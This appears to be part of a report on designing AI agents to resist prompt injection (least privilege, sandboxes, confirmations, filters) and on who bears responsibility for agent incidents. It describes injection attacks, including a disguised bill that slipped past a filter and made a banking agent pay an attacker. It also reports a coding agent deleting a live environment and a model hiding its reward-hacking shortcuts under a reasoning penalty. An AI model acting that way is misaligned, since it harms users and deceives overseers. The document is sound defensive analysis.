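Most deployers can set simpler limits without rebuilding the agent. The general principle is to give the agent only the access its task requires, which is called least privilege. An assistant that summarises mail, for example, does not need to search the company's files. A deployer can also grant access for one task and withdraw it afterwards, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from each day's mail.

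A list of allowed recipients would have stopped the leak to the outsider but not the resignation letter, because a chief executive would be on any such list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating internal mail as safe. An injected instruction could make the agent email a colleague from a real employee's account and ask them to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

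Numerical caps reduce the damage when a tricked agent sends something to an allowed recipient. The company could limit how many attachments each assistant can send per hour, and how many all its assistants can send in total. Caps protect money and bulk data better than secrets, because an attacker may want only one document.

A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files and network connections a program can use. It can prevent an agent from damaging the rest of a computer, but it usually allows or blocks whole channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injection can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

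OpenAI has a more selective check called Safe Url, meant for cases where an attacker has already persuaded ChatGPT. It is designed to detect when ChatGPT would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to continue. The check also covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

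Safe Url targets the kind of route that EchoLeak used to send data out, and users keep their ordinary links. But any check of this type has to recognise the information being sent, so an attacker has a reason to disguise it. Some developers instead stop agents from automatically opening any web address that is not already in a public index, which rules out an address that an attacker has just built around stolen data. The restriction also blocks harmless private links, such as an invitation to a shared document.

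### Asking the user first

Human confirmation is more flexible than a fixed rule because a person can allow an unusual request that the rule would block. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think confirmation would prevent many attacks on an email assistant if the user is vigilant enough. They expect the burden on the user to be fairly low on a desktop computer and much higher through a voice interface, where the user cannot easily inspect a draft. Even a careful reader might miss data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters.

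Employees find it hard to stay vigilant when they must approve an assistant's actions many times a day. If the assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, the employee answers 10,000 requests over 250 working days. If 20 of those requests are hostile, approving is right 499 times out of 500, and an employee who has learned this will soon click without reading. Costa and colleagues call this problem confirmation fatigue. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts that users passively click through may create the "illusion of oversight". These warnings are based on reasoning and general experience rather than measured approval rates for agents, but they fit the phishing trials, in which people mostly failed because their attention lapsed.

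Confirmation works better when it is reserved for exceptions. A system with labels can send routine messages without asking, and ask for confirmation only when an address comes from an untrusted email or a recipient lacks permission to read an attachment. The employee then sees a few requests a week, each with a specific reason. Some products are moving away from constant approval. Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, which relies on automatic checks, the default in its coding agent for several subscription plans.

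### Filters and monitoring

Filters are easy to add to an existing agent and don't reduce its abilities, but they fail as the model does, by misjudging a message. Willison objects to products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep sending new versions of a message until one gets through.

Published tests can overstate how well a filter works. Ma and colleagues evaluated ten defences, of which four were filters, two changed the prompt and four constrained the agent's actions. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 58.6% to zero, but an attacker that adapted to the defence raised it to 28.0%. PIGuard also deleted legitimate text that the agent needed, and task completion fell from 66.7% to 43.9%.

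One of the successful attacks shows why the filter failed. A user asked a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The standard injection was an urgent message to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removed most of it. The adaptive version looked like part of the bill, listing a small verification fee and a change of payment destination. PIGuard found no instruction to remove, and the agent paid the attacker.

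Requiring the user to supply the payee's details would have stopped this payment, but it would also have stopped an honest one, because the user had left those details to the file. Ma and colleagues found that, with PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything and in 54.2% when the user had left the choice of action to outside content. The higher figure comes from only 24 cases.

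The defences that constrained actions resisted attacks better. On the same model, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which limits tool calls according to the user's request, and 4.4% of the time against ROPE, which checks where sensitive details came from. Each lowered task completion on GPT-4o-mini by at most about seven percentage points, far less than CaMeL did. Ma and several of the other researchers also developed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

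Filters are still useful as an extra layer. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes software that scans all untrusted content before it reaches Claude and adjusts the model's behaviour when it detects an attack. Anthropic combines this with training but still describes a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

Monitoring is the last layer. A deployer can log every tool call and look for unusual patterns, such as an assistant opening a confidential file while summarising mail. An alert may arrive after the file has leaked, but it can help the deployer prevent the next leak. The logs also give an investigator a record that does not depend on the model's own account.

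### The email assistant after the repairs

The table applies each fix, by itself, to the invented assistant and the hostile email that made it leak a document.

| Fix | What the hostile email can still achieve | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept mail only from trusted senders | Nothing, unless the attacker controls a trusted mailbox | Help with mail from new customers, suppliers and applicants |
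| Remove the ability to send | A false or incomplete summary, or a leak through links and images if the display loads them | All automatic replies and forwarding |
| Remove file search | A false summary, a message in the employee's name, or a leak of other mail | Answers that draw on company documents |
| Fix the plan before reading, and check labels | A false summary, or false text in a message that the employee asked for | Open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever colleagues need" |
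| Allow only listed recipients | A harmful message or a confidential file sent to a colleague | Automatic replies to new contacts |
| Ask the employee before sending | The original leak, if the employee approves it | Work while the employee is away |
| Filter incoming mail | The original leak, if the wording passes the filter | Legitimate messages that resemble attacks |

A sensible redesign would combine several of these changes. To summarise mail, the scaffolding would give each message to a separate copy of the model with no tools. It would print the sender's actual address beside each summary and display the answer as plain text, without images or links from the emails. If the employee asked for an action, a planner would work only from the employee's words.

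The assistant could then send a message without confirmation if the employee had named the recipient and the recipient was allowed to read everything in it. In other cases the employee would have to confirm the message, and would see the address, whether it was outside the company, which files were attached and which email had supplied the address. A cap would cover all the company's assistants together.

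The employee now asks for a summary of the morning's mail, which includes the hostile email. The copy of the model that reads this email cannot search for the document or send it, so it cannot leak the document. The email also cannot affect the summaries of other messages. The attacker can still corrupt the summary of the hostile email, which might say, "Finance needs the contract sent to the auditors' new address today."

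If the employee believes this and tells the assistant to use the address in the email, the label triggers a confirmation request. If the employee types the address into a new message, the assistant has no part in the leak. The attacker is then deceiving a person, as in ordinary phishing, but with the advantage that the false request appears in the assistant's words.

The redesign makes some work slower. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who tells an assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. An assistant following a fixed plan can read the email, search past messages and write a reply, but the sender's text still influences what it searches for. A hidden instruction in the email could widen the search and conceal the results in the reply. The redesigned assistant would stop for approval whenever such a reply would send internal information outside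 the company, which might be most of the time. Summarising several messages together also becomes harder, because the model that combines them could carry a false claim from one email into the whole summary.

### Rules that someone has to write

CaMeL and FIDES enforce policies exactly, which helps only if the policies are right. Somebody has to decide which details must be trusted for every tool, and who may receive what. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each new set of tasks. An earlier team had run it on AgentDyn and recorded no successful attacks, but the agents also completed no tasks.

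Employees will press for exceptions to a policy so strict that it prevents work, but a policy that is too loose is a latent condition, as the exception for the Teams service was in EchoLeak.

Deployers can save labour by having a language model write the rules for each request, but the results are mixed. Progent does this, and on AgentDyn it reduced task completion to below 7% for both models tested. A system called DRIFT also uses a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. Unlike a fixed rule about recipients, a model acting as a judge may be swayed by an attacker's text.

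It is easier to limit what a tricked agent can do when the agent has a narrow purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for limited purposes. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from following a fixed plan, because outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes. AutoDojo's results cannot confirm this. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which include email, because the agents they tried often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

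### Where a more resistant model is still needed

Design limits help least when the agent's task is only to read and report. A policy can check who receives a summary but not whether the summary is true. Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still give its user misinformation. A manager who approves a payment because of a false summary may lose as much as if the agent had sent the money itself.

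A resistant model also matters when the user leaves the choice of actions to the agent. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The agent must read the list to find out which actions are needed, and anyone who can edit the page can add tasks. Progent and DRIFT often handle such requests by permitting only read-only tools, which is safe but leaves the tasks undone. Browsing and coding agents face the same difficulty throughout their work, because each page or error message affects what they should do next.

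In these cases the deployer can still limit the damage, for example with a spending cap, a sandbox or an account that holds nothing valuable. Within those limits, the model has to distinguish real tasks from planted ones. The model that does this best is worth using even if it completes fewer tasks or costs more to run. When the model summarises the morning's mail, the employee can also open the original message before acting on anything important in the summary.

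## Who answers for an incident when the system is the cause

Critics object that the system approach leaves nobody accountable. If the email assistant leaked a file because strangers could write to its mailbox, its permissions were broad and nobody had to confirm its messages, then no single person caused the leak. The company can then record a "system failure" without holding anyone responsible.

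A system consists largely of decisions people made. Someone at the company enabled the assistant to send messages, and someone decided it could do so without confirmation. An investigator who uses CAST works out what each person and organisation was responsible for, so a thorough system analysis usually identifies more responsible parties than a report that examines only the model.

This reply only partly answers the objection. A harmful result can come from a dozen decisions, each reasonable for the person who made it. In that case nobody deserves punishment, but without some other consequence the organisation has little reason to pay for a repair. One answer is to require whoever can make the repair to do so, whether or not they were at fault. The law on railway couplers, for example, made the railways pay for the repair without settling which managers were to blame for the deaths.

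### Honest error, risk-taking and recklessness

Hospitals and airlines that follow Reason's idea of a "just culture" commonly distinguish three kinds of conduct and respond to each differently:

- In an honest error, someone means to do the right thing but slips or misjudges the situation. The organisation supports that person and looks for the trap.
- In risk-taking, someone departs from a safe practice without appreciating the danger, or in the belief that the departure is justified. The organisation coaches that person and removes whatever made the shortcut attractive.
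- In recklessness, someone knows of a serious and unjustified danger and goes ahead. The organisation disciplines that person.

Suppose the email assistant leaked company files after an administrator gave it access to all of them. She may have meant to share one folder but ticked the wrong box on a confusing screen. She may have skipped the security review because it took six weeks and every other team skipped it too. Or she may have read a tester's warning that a hostile email could extract files, and switched on the access anyway to meet a launch date. Only the third case calls for discipline, although the leak is the same in all three.

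The second case is the hardest. The administrator took a risk, but so did the managers who allowed a six-week queue to build up, and disciplining her would not shorten the queue. If the employer decides what counts as reckless, it can tolerate a shortcut for years and then call it reckless on the day it causes a loss, even though the inquiry should also examine the employer's own conduct.

Companies fit these categories less neatly than people do, because one department may know of a danger while another makes the decision. It seems fair to treat a company as knowing what outsiders have told it through its own channels. Before Adnan Khan warned them on 1 January, Cline's maintainers could have made an honest mistake about their agent's access. The project then left that access in place for five more weeks, which was at least risk-taking, even if no individual maintainer had read his messages.

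### What each party knew and could have changed

The same questions help to divide responsibility for the leak among the attacker, the developer, the deployer and the user.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | That the email was a deception | The wording and timing of the email | Not sending it |
| Developer | That some injections succeed against the model, and how often in its own tests | The model's training, and what customers learn about its weaknesses | The model's resistance, and the advice about safe uses |
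| Deployer | That the assistant would read strangers' mail and could send files | Tools, permissions, confirmations and logs | Any of the design limits |
| User | That she wanted a summary of her mail | The wording of her request | Very little |

Under the system approach, the attacker still deserves most of the blame, having meant to do harm. But the company usually can't find the attacker, and stopping one attacker doesn't protect the mailbox from the next, so other people have to fix the weakness.

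A developer cannot promise that its model will never be manipulated, as OpenAI has admitted, but the developer can still be at fault for what it tells customers. If it sells a model as safe for handling email unsupervised when its own tests show regular failures, its customers bear the risk. Publishing failure rates gives deployers a basis for setting permissions.

By late 2026 a deployer can hardly claim not to know about prompt injection, but deployers differ more in how much they control. The company in the running example chose every permission itself. As far as Aim knew, Copilot's customers had no setting that would have stopped EchoLeak, so most of the deployer's responsibility in that case belonged to Microsoft.

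The employee who asked for a summary made no error. She would be more to blame if she had switched off a confirmation step that the company required. A broad request such as "deal with whatever colleagues need" would be a weaker reason to blame her, because companies buy assistants so that employees can make such requests.

More than one party can have something to fix, and one party's fix doesn't excuse another from making its own. In a similar example, Ezell and colleagues combine better screening of an agent's input with blocking its access to websites known to contain malicious text.

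### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the person's expense, which Elish notes can happen by accident or by intention.

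One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

The operators had acted on false information. A relief valve had jammed open and was draining the cooling water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that too much water was flowing. The accident began with a blockage in a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures",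 the accident would have been minor.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to the control they had. An investigator can check for such a mismatch by asking what the person could see and what they could have done about it. The concept doesn't determine how much blame would be right, and it doesn't cover people who neglected a task they were well able to do.

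When a system failure allows an AI agent to be manipulated, the person most likely to be blamed is the employee who clicked "approve". A company might add a confirmation step that does nothing for security because it shows too little to reveal an attack, and then blame a leak on the employee who approved the action.

### "User error" at Amazon

Two disputes at Amazon show how a label can move responsibility. Neither case involved a prompt injection or any other attack.

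The first concerned an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

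Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption had affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

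"User error" is an odd name for this cause. Somebody left the misconfigured role in place before the agent acted, so it is a latent condition in Reason's terms. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a news summary, adds that Kiro normally needed two people to approve a change, but it had its user's permissions, which were wider than expected. Amazon's repair also addressed the system rather than one careless user, by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

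Amazon's comparison with manual action is only partly convincing. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but the substitution test depends on whether a competent engineer would have done so, and Amazon offered no evidence about that.

OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) treats the outage as a malfunction of Kiro and calls the changes unauthorised, though it is an AI-generated database entry that does not represent the organisation's official views. If Kiro malfunctioned, the people who build it have to act. If the outage was "foreseeable", as the senior employee said, responsibility lies with the managers who decided how much the agent could do alone. If it was "user error", as Amazon said, responsibility lies with whoever set or used the permissions. All three groups work for Amazon, which makes Kiro, uses it and employs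 the engineers. But Amazon also sells AI agents to its cloud customers, and of these explanations, "user error" does the least harm to the product.

The second dispute followed a run of outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that four serious incidents occurred in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a review meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting.

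Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have.

That last admission is a system explanation, even though it contains the words "user error". The engineer followed wrong advice from a tool at work, which looks like an honest error unless there was reason to distrust the advice. The deleted reference is harder to judge, because whoever removed it may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding an embarrassing subject. An outsider would need the incident records to tell which.

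### When a label shields someone

A deployer that granted broad permissions can describe a leak as "model error". That may be accurate, but it does not settle who was at fault. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access, meaning more tools than a task requires, among the causes of incidents. In the running example, the deployer chose that access. If the developer had told the deployer the model's failure rate, the deployer could have predicted some leaks.

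The defence is stronger if the developer misled the deployer. Suppose the developer's salesperson said the model could safely handle any email, and the deployer set the permissions accordingly. The developer would then share responsibility for the permissions as well as the model. Even so, a careful deployer would ask how the developer had tested the claim and how many attempts the attacker had been allowed in those tests.

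Calling an incident a "system failure" can shield a developer in the same way, because the developer can answer every complaint about a weak model by saying that the deployer should have restricted it. Anthropic's first account of its models' attacks on real companies shows this danger, although nobody had injected instructions in that case. The label "operational errors" drew attention to the open internet connection and away from the models' own reasoning. A vendor that ships a product with every permission switched on has made part of the deployer's choice.

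The reporting form can make a convenient label harder to use. In the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, the reporter first describes the system's observable behaviour, leaving out causal explanations. The reporter can later tick several suspected factors, including the model, the deployment, user behaviour, the organisation and gaps in governance. A company could still tick only "user behaviour", but its answer would appear beside a plain description of what the agent did, and a regulator could ask why it had left the other boxes empty.

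### Whether a model hides its mistakes when penalised

One argument for a just culture is that it is fair, and another is that people who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes. The fairness argument has little bearing on retraining a model, which is a repair to a product. The argument about reporting might also seem irrelevant, since a model has no career to protect.

Google nevertheless found something similar in a model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacking" to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

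During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its answers that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

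Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty reduced the talk. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty increased the cheating, because a model may find more shortcuts as training continues even without the penalty.

If a hospital disciplines nurses based on their own incident reports, they can avoid trouble by making fewer mistakes or by writing fewer reports. Penalising an AI agent for its written reasoning creates a similar problem, because the agent can avoid the penalty by leaving out the incriminating words, whether or not its conduct changes. In both cases the organisation loses evidence and may believe that safety has improved.

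The mechanism is different, however. A nurse who conceals a mistake understands the threat and acts to avoid it, whereas training only has to make the penalised words less likely, which requires neither fear nor a plan to deceive. The model also still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run.

The damage from such a penalty seems to depend on its strength. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that mild pressure on a model's reasoning could make an agent more capable and better behaved, while strong pressure taught it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects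 that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake.

None of these results concerns prompt injection, but they suggest how a developer should respond to it. After the leak, the developer can train the model not to send the file, but should avoid penalising it for writing that the email looked suspicious, because the next investigator may need such a statement. Correcting the action without penalising the account of it is the nearest equivalent of a just culture for a model.

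The original argument still applies fully to staff. An administrator who expects to be fired has a reason not to mention a permission she forgot to remove, and an engineer may keep quiet about a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that four clearly described a way for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Some of the others may have such channels but not publish them.

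### What the law requires

The main reporting laws apply to events much more serious than a leaked document. The table gives the rules as Sidhu and colleagues described them in July 2026.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the event | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control of a model; certain deception by a model against its developer |
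| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's SB 53 places the duty to report on the developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones. A company that only uses such a model in an email assistant has no duty under that provision. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

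An injection could lead to a serious incident under the EU Act, for example if it caused an agent to disrupt a power grid. It is less clear whether the leak in the running example would qualify. It might if the file contained personal data and the leak breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, or if the financial loss was large enough to count as serious harm to property. But Article 73 is aimed at "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit decisions, and an ordinary email assistant probably isn't one. Data protection law might still require the company to report a leak of personal data.

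Under SB 53 the leak would almost certainly not count. The law has only one category that requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law has no equivalent category for people who deceive a model.

Even a reportable incident may not be investigated thoroughly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of large models can meet their duties under the Act. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Code's third draft called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis", but that the EU had not explained how to conduct one or what information to use. A developer could satisfy this requirement by writing only that an attacker had injected instructions, or that the deployer had granted too much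 access. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

### Who holds the evidence, and who investigates

Sidhu and colleagues call the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap. It is especially likely to affect injection incidents because the evidence is spread across several companies. The developer may hold the model's reasoning, the deployer the permissions and tool logs, and a mail provider the original message. No single company can see every sign of harm, and only two of the 11 developers in the survey clearly described a way to trace their models' outputs downstream.

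Automated monitoring does not detect every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. People are less likely to report an incident if an injection tells the agent to hide what it has done. The review recommends logs that reveal tampering and allow independent verification. It also acknowledges the risk to privacy, since removing names from logs does not always protect the people concerned.

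The review says less about who would do the verification. Its template is designed for reports to an external body, but the review says little about who would have the power to investigate them. In practice, the company involved usually writes the main account. Cline wrote its own postmortem, Anthropic examined its own models, and Amazon decided how to describe its own outages. These accounts can be frank, as when Anthropic revised its earlier view, but readers have to trust that the company selected the evidence fairly.

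Investigating AI agent incidents the way aviation accidents are investigated would require powers that no voluntary database has. Investigators would have to obtain logs before a company deleted them, run the exact version of the model, and question the people who set its permissions. They could not investigate every failed prompt injection, so they would need a threshold for opening a case, based on potential harm as well as actual damage. They would also have to decide how much of their evidence a victim could use in court. Companies that fear claims resist handing over evidence, but victims might be unable to prove their case without it.

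Such an inquiry might sometimes need only a few records. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause of the December outage but never released it. With that report, the settings of the misconfigured role and a record of Kiro's actions, an independent investigator could probably establish whether "user error" was a fair description.
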